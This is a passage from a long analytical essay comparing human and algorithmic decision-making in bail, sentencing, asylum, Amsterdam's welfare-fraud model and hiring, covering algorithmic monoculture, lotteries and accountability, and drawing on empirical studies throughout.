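Complete data would still not settle how many people to jail. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the model would help however a society weighs crime against detention. Narayanan accepts this but points out that society must still decide how to weigh them. He describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a certain crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. The choices were hypothetical,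 and other questions might produce different answers. But if the survey is even roughly right, a model that detains as many people as judges do, with fewer failures, could still detain far too many.

### How well anyone can predict

A model may also beat judges without being very accurate. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested COMPAS, the commercial risk tool at issue in *State v. Loomis*. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants, drawn from a set of 1,000 from Broward County, Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

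Individual participants were right about 62 per cent of the time on average. The majority view of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than a hundred items.

Unlike judges, the participants learned after each answer whether it was right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment and found that, without this feedback, people generally did worse than algorithms. We therefore can't assume that lay people would match a risk tool in court. The result for the two-item formula is a more lasting problem for COMPAS, because a court could apply the formula by hand. All these studies also depend on police and court records, so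 a person who reoffends without being caught is counted as not reoffending. A model can therefore appear accurate partly by predicting where the police look.

Some outcomes may be impossible to predict well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used years of detailed data on children and their families to predict outcomes such as eviction and material hardship by the time the children were fifteen. A welfare office might want to predict the same outcomes. According to Conversable Economist, none of the teams predicted accurately, and for single events such as a parent losing a job they did only slightly better than chance. Their predictions were "much better at predicting each other than at predicting the truth". Several models that agree about a claimant may therefore all be making the same mistake.

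Narayanan complains that buyers often don't ask whether a tool predicts anything. As far as he knows, companies that sell automated hiring tools have let outsiders audit the tools for bias but never for whether they identify good workers. A tool could treat men and women equally and still be useless for choosing whom to hire. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video interview, one tool gave the same candidate a much higher score.

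Even an accurate prediction of who is at risk may not identify who would benefit from help. Narayanan imagines two students with the same high risk of leaving college, one who is struggling with the work and one who plans to start a company. Only the first would gain much from extra teaching. A hardship office could likewise predict evictions perfectly and still not know whose eviction a payment would prevent.

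### Judges who depart from a score

Many courts give judges a risk score and let them depart from it, so researchers can test whether the departures improve decisions. The finding Sunstein cites about 90 per cent of judges comes from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, and applies only to bail decisions in which judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. For nine judges in ten, the overrides gave worse results than the algorithm would have, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other tenth improved on the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked and reacted less to dramatic events.

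Officials can therefore find real exceptions, but most of these judges did not do so reliably. A court could try to let only its best judges override the score. To identify them, it would need to follow up many of each judge's decisions and deal again with the missing-outcomes problem, which Angelova and colleagues needed special statistical methods to handle. Narayanan adds that researchers still know little about how the best judges work or whether others could learn from them.

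These results treat misconduct before trial as the outcome to avoid, but judges may have other aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. This leniency is a mistake if only reoffending matters, but courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less, so the judges were also pursuing a recognised aim of sentencing that the score did not take into account. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how often judges predict badly.

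The effect of a score can also depend on which judges use it. Narayanan cites Stevenson's earlier research on Kentucky, where risk assessment benefited white defendants more than black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties responded to the score by releasing more people, while judges in more mixed urban areas changed their practice less. Within a given county, release increased by similar amounts for black and white defendants. The score was no more biased than the judges had been, so an audit of the score alone would have missed the disparity.

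### The luck of the judge

Differences between judges can reveal error even when nobody knows the right answers. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag examined about 140,000 asylum decisions by American immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent.

Claims were allocated roughly at random, so these two judges should have seen similar ones. If they did, they would have disagreed about at least 83 claims in every 100. If each claim has one right answer, one judge would be wrong in every disagreement, so at least one of them would be wrong in more than 40 per cent of claims. This would not follow if asylum law permitted either answer, but it would have to do so for most Colombian claims, which is hard to believe. A fixed model would treat identical claims alike, but it could do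 so by refusing almost everyone, as the stricter judge did.

The findings of a more famous study of inconsistency are much less secure. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, most of them on requests for parole. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65 per cent after a meal break. Many readers concluded that hunger or fatigue makes judges less likely to grant parole.

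Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last in a session. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner later showed in simulations that ordinary scheduling could produce much of the effect. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will make more unfavourable rulings then without being any harsher.

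The study therefore leaves it uncertain whether meals affected anyone's freedom. The claim is still often stated as fact. For example, *Golem.AI*, an essay on validating AI decision systems, lists "harsher sentences before lunch" among the known failings of judges.

Researchers could avoid such problems by giving the same file to many judges, but *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that recruiting them has proved impractical, partly because judges take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. Its researchers instead train a separate model on each judge's past rulings and compare the models' answers to the same case. This is a reasonable substitute, though a model may miss something the judge would have noticed in a new case. Some judges do agree to take part in experiments, and researchers have been able to compare them directly with language models.

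### Language models as judges

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decisions against the two defendants differed by 45 per cent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 32 judges across four versions of the case.

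Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Students in the same experiment had behaved similarly. Posner and Saran tried several instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, with little success.

The contrast may not hold for judges in general. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident and found no evidence that sympathy affected them. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Some were supposed to use a fixed rule (the law of the place where the accident happened) and others a looser standard (the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case). The study found at best weak evidence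 that the law influenced their decisions. Lutzi (2023) published the researchers' summary, which adds that the judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs, and that those given the looser standard tended to decide as the fixed rule would require.

Posner described a similar test of language models in a lecture in April 2026. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the models applied the rules on choice of law consistently and without mistakes, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the law or the facts wrong. The experiment counted every departure from the law as an error. Misreading a fact is clearly an error, but under a loose standard a judge may depart from the expected answer by using discretion that the law gives her.

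The sympathetic judges in the war-crimes appeal are a harder case. Posner and Saran ask whether a model that follows the law more accurately is a better judge or a worse one. They think the answer may depend more on old disputes about the nature of law than on progress in AI. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom may be "one and the same".

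The precedent was weak, so the judges may have had room to decide either way, and they may have learned from experience to notice an injustice that students miss. In his lecture, Posner asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges. But the judges may also have learned that nobody will stop them from favouring people they like, and the experiment's results fit both explanations.

A judge who is moved by a defendant's character but writes only about precedent gives nobody the chance to disagree with the real reason. Virginia's judges, by contrast, could openly say that they were lenient because a defendant was nineteen, and a higher court could consider whether that was a good reason. Cox's judge also leaves out what tipped his decision, but it was a coin toss, which can't favour attractive defendants. On this evidence, departing from precedent out of sympathy looks like discretion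 if the law leaves room for it and the judge is willing to state the reason. Otherwise it is closer to bias, even when the result is kind.

The models' consistency is also limited because different models can give opposite answers. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked models whether a party should break a contract when paying compensation would cost less than keeping it. On identical cases, one model recommended breaking the contract 3.9 per cent of the time and another 100 per cent. Telling the models to act as attorneys made some more likely to recommend a breach and others less likely. An office that replaces forty officials with one such model removes the differences between the officials, but its choice of supplier may determine what every claimant receives.

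*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) finds that on other legal questions, models disagree with each other far less than people do, even across different model families, settings and prompts. It also recalculates data from an earlier study of the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Three leading models were about as far from the average human answer as a typical person was (about 20 to 24 percentage points, compared with 21 to 23). This is a respectable result, but it doesn't prove that the models had the meaning right.

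Agreement among models can also be mistaken for accuracy. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, had three models and three people grade the same legal reasoning. The models agreed with one another on how to rank the systems under test. They matched the people's labels 96 to 98 per cent of the time on whether something occurred in the text, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. The people hardly agreed with one another about how comprehensive the reasoning was, so there was little human standard for the models to match on that criterion.

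### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tested a model on real welfare applications and, unusually, also examined its caseworkers for bias. Caseworkers check each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city built the model, called Smart Check, to take over the first check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more real problems among them.

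The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics of each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality and age. It flagged anyone with a score above 0.56 as "investigation worthy". According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that staff had applied this label subjectively. The model was therefore partly learning to predict the opinions of staff.

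The city considered unnecessary investigations the most important error, but there are several ways to compare how often different groups face them. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
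| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures. On the last it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When groups differ in how often they need investigating, making a model fairer on one measure generally makes it less fair on another.

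The model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals, whereas the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city reweighted the training cases until the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the new version also seemed 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

These gains did not last when the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in 2023. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. The city ended the project that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 on it and another €35,000 on consultants.

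Part of the failure has a simple explanation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants and the city could easily have raised it. Nobody has explained the reversal of the bias as convincingly.

The pilot was a weaker comparison than it could have been. Pulitzer Center says that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers, so the city could not compare the model's decisions with theirs during the pilot. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the model was compared with the caseworkers' earlier record on other applications.

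The result is still a strong reason not to buy a model because it did well in tests on old files. It gives little support to the caseworkers, since the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. The city has promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

### Decisions with nothing to check them against

An investigator in Amsterdam can at least establish whether an applicant declared all her savings, but for many decisions no fact discovered later can show whether they were right. *Golem.AI* compares this difficulty to one that the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch described in science. Scientists know that a new instrument works if it gives the right result, but sometimes they can only learn the right result by using the instrument. They then settle the question by persuading one another rather than by a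 decisive test.

An office faces a similar circularity when its officials' past decisions are its only standard for testing a model. If the model is meant to improve on the officials, its disagreement with them could be a sign of success or failure, and the office has no independent way to tell which. The office could have its most careful officials decide some claims slowly and train a model to copy them. This would be sensible if careful officials decide better, but *Golem.AI* points out that the office would again be assuming that they do.

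The essay takes its argument too far by including lending among the decisions without an objective standard. A bank can see whether its borrowers repay, although it can't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Criminal sentencing fits the argument better. A court can learn whether an offender was convicted again, but nothing that happens later can show that four years was the right sentence and five was too long.

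Narayanan gives a reason to doubt that an office can solve this problem by writing down its standard in advance. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators seldom agree on their values before looking for the policy that best serves them. In his account, they discover how much they value speed or accuracy by choosing between particular policies that offer more of one and less of the other. If he was right, the hardship office may not know how much weight it gives to looking after a parent until someone asks for money on that ground. Narayanan does not think this rules out algorithms, but he wants institutions to work out their goals while they build and test a model, and to do so in a form that the public can understand.

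Noise audits and tests using pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name can expose a bad decision-maker even when people disagree about the right answer. But a decision-maker that always refused carers could pass both tests.

The evidence supports the better-decision argument where someone can later observe the outcome. Formulas have usually predicted as well as professionals or better, though the advantage has often been small, and a minority of professionals have beaten them by using information the formulas lacked. Amsterdam's experience shows that a particular model can still fail in use, so an office would have to test its own. None of this evidence shows whether people or models are better at deciding what counts as exceptional hardship. If the office followed the claimant for a year after refusing her, it would learn whether she lost her flat, but it would still have to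 decide whether it had owed her the money.

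## Whether human judgement keeps alternatives open in practice

Defenders of undecidability claim that human judgement keeps alternative futures open, while Amoore claims that a model's output forecloses them. Nobody can observe an alternative future, but the claim implies three things that evidence can bear on:

- A person whom one decision-maker refuses can succeed with another.
- Decision-makers who differ let an institution learn what would have happened if it had decided otherwise.
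- Rules change because some decision-maker departs from them.

Much of the evidence comes from hiring, because people apply for many jobs but can usually ask only one welfare office for a hardship payment.

### Five employers and 10,000 applicants

If 10,000 people apply to the same five employers and each employer refuses 30 per cent of them, the number refused by all five depends on whether the refusals are independent. If they are, so that a refusal by one employer doesn't change the chance of a refusal by another, each person's chance of being refused by all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243, which amounts to about 24 people. If all five employers use one model with one threshold, they all refuse the same 3,000 people.

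Human employers' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because employers often share prejudices. Suppose that half the applicants face a 50 per cent chance of refusal from each employer and the other half face a 10 per cent chance. Each employer still refuses 30 per cent overall, but all five now refuse about 156 of the same applicants (5,000 × 0.5⁵ + 5,000 × 0.1⁵), almost all from the disfavoured half.

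| Pattern of refusals | People whom all five employers refuse |
|---|---|
| Independent, 30% for everyone | 24 |
| 50% for half the applicants, 10% for the rest | 156 |
| One shared model and threshold | 3,000 |

Prejudice can close the rest of the gap. If all five employers refused every member of a minority that made up 30 per cent of the applicants, they would shut out 3,000 people without using a computer. The results are also the same if the disfavoured half are less qualified rather than disliked, so the number of people whom every employer refuses does not show that anyone treated them unfairly.

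Researchers call the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". The danger for applicants is outcome homogenisation, in which every decision-maker refuses the same people. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that one employer who rejects people for a silly reason does not usually wrong them, since nobody has a general duty to pursue their own aims efficiently. But if most employers buy a tool that relies on the same silly reason, it can exclude someone from much of working life, and that needs a justification. In their view the scale of the exclusion matters more than the silliness, so even an accurate tool may need more justification than its usefulness to employers. Their argument about single decisions applies to private employers and lenders, but not to a welfare office, which would be breaking its own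 rules if it refused a claim for a silly reason.

A shared model can also make the employers worse off. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person in turn from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm usually gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas a fresh ranking would add information about who is good. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two firms would hire better people on average if both ranked the candidates themselves. Kleinberg and Raghavan call the private ranking a "human evaluator", but their proof relies only on the two rankings being independent, so the result would also hold for two unrelated algorithms.

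### What happened to real applicants

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each position compared their play with that of current employees. On average, the models declined to recommend 41.8 per cent of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because employers seldom look further at these applicants.

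Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently refused 41.8 per cent of its applicants, the figures would have been about 3 per cent and less than 0.02 per cent. This comparison is rough because positions differed in how many people they refused, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for those differences and still found more people refused everywhere than chance would produce.

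This is partly because applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days, so the supplier reused one set of game results for every application in that period. Someone who played badly because she had a cold would have that result count in all her applications for most of a year, whereas a candidate who is nervous at a human interview can try again at another one the following week.

The supplier's models differed, however, and left applicants some alternatives. When the researchers had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, 52 models recommended even the least successful applicant. But applicants could still struggle to find the positions whose models would recommend them. In a more realistic simulation, where applicants tried only positions connected to the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being refused everywhere below 0.1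 per cent, compared with ten if refusals had been independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The pattern of refusals was close to what would be expected if each company decided independently. The experiment can't show that human employers give people fresh chances and algorithms do not, because its designers had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, which removes the main reason for sensible employers to agree. Some of the companies also probably used algorithms. Nobody measured how good the pymetrics applicants were, so some of the people refused everywhere may have been unsuitable for all the jobs they tried.

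### When different models agree

An employer may still face the problem if it buys a different model than its competitors use. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports that models trained on shared data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes. Results were mixed for models that developers had adapted from one large general model, because the method of adaptation made a considerable difference.

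Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested language models from ten suppliers. They gave each model a vacancy and two short career profiles and asked which person to call for interview. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person more than half the time. Random choices would have excluded about 1 per cent of candidates. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, excluded 5.6 per cent. The finished versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers, excluded 17.3 per cent.

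Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, since the finished models gave more weight to skills, degrees and past jobs. So the models excluded more people partly because they had become better at the task. But they had also become less favourable to older applicants, excluding 20.1 per cent of candidates over 40 and 14.5 per cent of those under 40 with otherwise identical profiles. An older applicant who suspected one employer's model of bias would gain little by trying another's.

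The result shows that using ten suppliers does not guarantee ten independent opinions. The 17.3 per cent figure does not estimate how many people would be left without work, because the models were fairly small and a candidate who loses one comparison might win the next against a weaker rival.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models' errors rather than their choices, but its figures need a human comparison before they can show that models are unusually alike. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. Some correlation is expected among any forecasters, because they face the same outcomes. Two people who answered "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors even if neither had influenced the other.

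### A fixed number of jobs

Manish Raghavan helped to show that a shared algorithm can harm employers, but later defended monoculture against many of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that the usual arithmetic depends on employers hiring everyone above a fixed threshold, whereas real employers have a limited number of vacancies. If the five employers have 1,400 vacancies each, they will hire 7,000 of the 10,000 applicants and leave 3,000 without a job, whether or not they share a model. Once one employer has hired the people at the top of a shared list, the next has to go further down.

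Variety changes who is left out, and not always for the better. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates Ann, Ben, Cal and another ranks them Cal, Ben, Ann. Each firm hires its favourite, and Ben gets no job, although neither firm put him last. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone's results come from one list. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) finds that variety also has the drawback of giving a much larger advantage to applicants who can send many applications. Those applicants tend to be wealthier.

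This reply is strong where the number of places is fixed and the places get filled. But some places may stay empty, because firms that see the same scores may all interview the same people. If three firms make an offer to the same candidate, two have to start again or leave the job empty. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies this problem by counting how many applicants end up with a job.

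The reply is weaker for decisions that do not allocate a fixed number of places. Granting one person asylum does not normally require a judge to refuse another, so if every judge adopted the same severe model, more people could be refused overall. Hardship payments fall in between. An office that always spends its whole budget will help about the same number of people under either system, but if an office pays everyone who qualifies, the number will depend on which system it uses.

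The claimant with the sick father also lacks the job applicant's choice of employers. She can only apply again and hope for a different official. A fixed model would score the same file 0.58 again. With forty officials she has a real second chance, but so does everyone else willing to keep applying, and the people with the greatest need may be the least able to persist.

### Learning from disagreement

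Differences between officials can show an institution what its decisions do. Suppose the hardship office allocates claims at random. One official pays 60 per cent of hers and another pays 40 per cent. A year later, landlords have evicted 20 per cent of the first official's claimants and 26 per cent of the second's. Since chance decided who saw which official, the two groups should have started out alike, and the office can estimate the effect of a payment:

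(26% − 20%) ÷ (60% − 40%) = 0.3

For every ten extra people the generous official pays, about three avoid eviction. Economists use the same method to study the effects of prison sentences and pre-trial detention. The method rests on two further assumptions. The first is that the officials affect evictions only through their payments, which would be false if the generous one also gave better advice about landlords. The second is that the generous official would pay everyone the strict one would pay. Even if both hold, the estimate covers only the claimants whom one official would pay and the other would not. Those are probably the difficult cases, including people who care for a parent.

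An office that uses one model loses these comparisons but can make another. Claimants who score 0.59 and 0.61 are likely to be very similar, yet only the second gets paid, so the office can compare what happens to people just below and just above the threshold. This would work for the hardship claimant at 0.58 but would reveal nothing about people who score 0.30.

As with bail, an institution often cannot observe what the people it refused would have done. This problem gets worse when a model learns from its own decisions. Suppose an employer knows that 60 per cent of recruits from college A do well, and tries five people from college B, where the true figure is 70 per cent. The chance that two or fewer of the five do well is about 16 per cent. If that happens, a model that always picks whoever looks best will stop choosing people from college B, and will never collect the evidence that would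 correct its mistake. If five employers each ran this trial separately, the chance that all five would get such a poor result is about 1 in 8,700.

Hedden and Raghavan regard this as perhaps the best objection to monoculture. They prove that if everyone always chooses what currently looks best, then over a long enough period separate groups of decision-makers are together more likely to discover the best option than one group that shares all its information. Simulated hiring gave a similar result, even though the firms could not all hire the same person and so some had to try lower-ranked candidates.

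Human decision-makers can also fail to discover their mistakes. An official who thinks that single fathers exaggerate their troubles will refuse their claims and hear no more about them. Her colleague may think otherwise, which protects the institution, but only if someone allocates claims fairly, records the decisions and follows up the claimants. If an office does none of these things, claimants are still treated unfairly because the decision depends on which official they get, and the office learns nothing from the differences.

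### Predictions that make themselves true

A refusal can also produce evidence that seems to support it, when the prediction behind it is self-fulfilling. Suppose a lender's model gives a shopkeeper a poor score, so the lender charges her a very high interest rate. She cannot keep up with the payments, so she defaults. The lender then trains the next version of the model on data that includes her default, and it rates people like her as bad risks. An auditor who checked only whether low-scoring borrowers defaulted would conclude that the model was accurate.

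Hiring can work this way over a longer period. Bommasani and colleagues cite research suggesting that long unemployment reduces a person's chance of further interviews. If every model rejects an applicant for a year, the gap in her employment becomes a reason for the next employer to reject her too. This has always been possible with human employers, since career gaps put them off as well, but a shared model adds the risk that no employer will hire her anyway.

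To detect a self-fulfilling prediction, an institution needs to compare what happens to similar people whom it treats differently. If the lender gave some low-scoring borrowers the ordinary rate and they repaid, it would learn that its high rate had caused many of the defaults. A lenient employee could create that comparison by accident, but the lender could also create it by setting some rates at random.

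### Who starts a change in the rules

Rules can change after one decision-maker departs from them and others follow. The New York court changed a rule this way in *Riggs v. Palmer*, when it refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim. A hardship official who pays a carer for the first time may also change a rule, on a smaller scale, if a colleague cites her decision or a tribunal approves it.

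Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, worry that automated courts would make such departures less welcome. They contrast "equitable justice", in which judges use discretion and moral judgement, with "codified justice", the routine application of standard procedures. They expect AI to encourage codified justice because it is efficient and at least looks impartial, and they think lawyers and the public would come to value it more. An official who paid a carer against the usual practice might then seem unreliable rather than perceptive. Hildebrandt thinks that code freezes an interpretation of the rules, whereas Re and Solow-Niederman worry that people might stop wanting to change it.

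They are making a prediction about attitudes, and what they describe can happen without computers. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that they accept codified justice is not new and cite federal sentencing as a precedent. Legislators have often preferred fixed rules to discretion because they did not trust judges.

The stronger claim that trained models cannot start a change, because they can only repeat the past, is nearly right for a fixed statistical model but fits recent language models less well. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, the models tended to prefer black applicants to white ones with the same profile. The large experiment with invented applications had found the opposite among American employers, with black applicants about 2 percentage points less likely to get a call. The base version of IBM's Granite 4 treated older and younger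 applicants equally, but the finished version was 10 percentage points less likely to call the older ones. Whatever caused these preferences, the models were not simply reproducing what employers had done before.

Departing from past practice can make decisions worse, as the prejudice against older applicants shows. There is also evidence that a language model may depart too little. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o followed a weak precedent that had no detectable effect on experienced judges. This is a tendency to follow the rules it was given, however, and people can change those rules. An office that decided to count care for a parent as hardship could add a sentence to the model's instructions and apply the change to every claim the next morning.

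A model could therefore spread a change faster than officials would, but the office might find it harder to learn that a change was needed. Under the old system, one official could pay a carer and see whether anyone objected. Under the new one, the first payment to a carer may have to wait until a manager decides to pay all of them, which is a much larger step. The office could avoid this by having the model pass on any letter containing an argument the guidance does not cover. Someone with authority would then have to read those letters and sometimes accept their arguments.

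### Openness without human deciders

An institution may learn from variation between its officials' decisions, but claimants bear the harm. Someone who happened to see the stricter official may lose her home. If variation is valuable mainly for the chances and knowledge it produces, an institution could try to produce them more fairly.

One method is a lottery. Suppose 200 hardship claims score close to the threshold and the office can afford to pay only 100, so it draws lots. A year later, landlords have evicted 12 of the people it paid and 30 of those it refused, so the payments prevented about 18 evictions. This is better evidence than the office could get by comparing two officials, because chance alone decided who was paid. Each claimant also had the same chance of being paid, whether or not an official liked them.

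Employers could also use chance, as Creel recommends. If each of the five employers with a shared model let through a random 5 per cent of the 3,000 people below the threshold, about 680 of them would get past at least one employer. The other 2,320 would still be rejected by all five, so a small amount of randomness would help far fewer people than independent judgement would.

Lotteries are harder to defend when people's claims are unequal. The philosopher John Broome thinks people with weaker claims should still have some chance, in proportion to the strength of their claims. Hedden and Raghavan suspect that fairness may instead require giving the job to whoever has the strongest claim. They also note that spreading chances more widely need not bring them closer to Broome's ideal. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90 and 10 per cent, choosing the stronger one comes closer than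 tossing a coin. And if the rules entitle the hardship claimant to a payment, denying it to her by lottery wrongs her just as denying it by mistake would. Lotteries are easiest to justify where the rules permit either answer or there is not enough money for everyone with a good claim.

Another method is deliberate exploration, in which a model gives extra weight to options with little evidence behind them. It might rank applicants by how good they could plausibly be, rather than by its best estimate. An applicant from an unfamiliar college would then rank higher because the model's estimate for her is less certain. Hedden and Raghavan describe a study of one large company's hiring data in which this approach selected a more diverse group than models that always chose the highest estimate. An employer might be reluctant to take such risks for knowledge that will mostly help it later, although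 large online platforms already experiment this way.

Institutions could also use several different models or combine them into one. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a single ranking that pooled the information from many separate rankings led to better hires than the separate rankings did, and in the simulations of learning it identified good candidates about as well as they did. Hedden and Raghavan concede that pooling may be impractical, particularly if it means asking every hiring manager for an opinion. The results from Bone and colleagues suggest a further problem, because pooling models that share a bias against older applicants would preserve that bias.

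### What officials could still add

These methods can supply second chances and evidence about refused people without leaving the decision to an official. They are less useful for discovering a reason that nobody has recorded. If the hardship claimant wins a payment by lottery and keeps her flat, the office learns that the payment helped someone who scored 0.58, but not that caring for her father mattered. Even after a thousand draws, the office could compare only the features in its database. An official who pays her and writes "cares for sick father" gives the office a new factor to look for in other claims.

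This is an advantage of judgement over chance, but only if the official noticed something relevant and wrote it down. Much human variation comes from mood, habit or dislike, and gives the office nothing to investigate. People can also contribute what they notice without making the decisions. An official could interview a sample of claimants and report what the database omits, while a language model could search the letters for common circumstances that the database has no field for.

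The office could find out how much its officials add by asking them to give a reason whenever they depart from the model, and counting the reasons that contain a fact or an argument the model could not have used. Most of the reasons may be only that the claimant seemed honest. If one reason in twenty is something like "cares for sick father", the office would have good grounds for keeping officials who can depart from the score, and for reading what they write.

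## Who answers for a decision

An official who refuses a hardship claim can write down why, and the claimant can then question that official. When a model's score settles the claim, the claimant may not know whom to ask. Accountability has three parts: explanation, justification and sanction. Explaining the refusal means saying what produced it. Justifying it means giving reasons why it was right, or at least permissible, under the rules. Sanction means that somebody bears the consequences if it was wrong, such as dismissal, damages or public blame. A person who can supply one of these often cannot supply the others. For example, a burglar can explain how he broke a window but cannot justify it, and a minister may resign over a mistake that she can neither explain nor justify.

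### From the official to the engineer

Suppose the department that runs the hardship office bought its model from a vendor, whose engineers trained it on the department's old files. Each person the claimant could ask about the refusal of her claim has something to tell her.

| | Explanation | Justification | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | She scored 0.58 and the office pays at 0.60 | None, unless the official considered the claim | Discipline or dismissal |
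| Department | Why it bought the model and chose 0.60 | The threshold keeps spending within the budget | Court orders, compensation, political blame |
| Vendor | How the model performed in tests | The model met the terms of the contract | Damages or a lost contract |
| Model-builder | Which recorded facts lowered her score | The training method was sound | Mostly through the employer |

Together they can explain a lot, and a court or an employer could penalise any of them. But none of them can say why this woman, who has her father living with her and owes two months' rent, should go without the money. Under the old system, an official could have given her a reason, though it might have been a bad one.

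Complex systems make it harder to assign responsibility after something goes wrong, because people and technology share the tasks and affect one another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. But computers are not the only cause of this difficulty, since ministries divided work among many people long before they had computers.

### What produced the refusal

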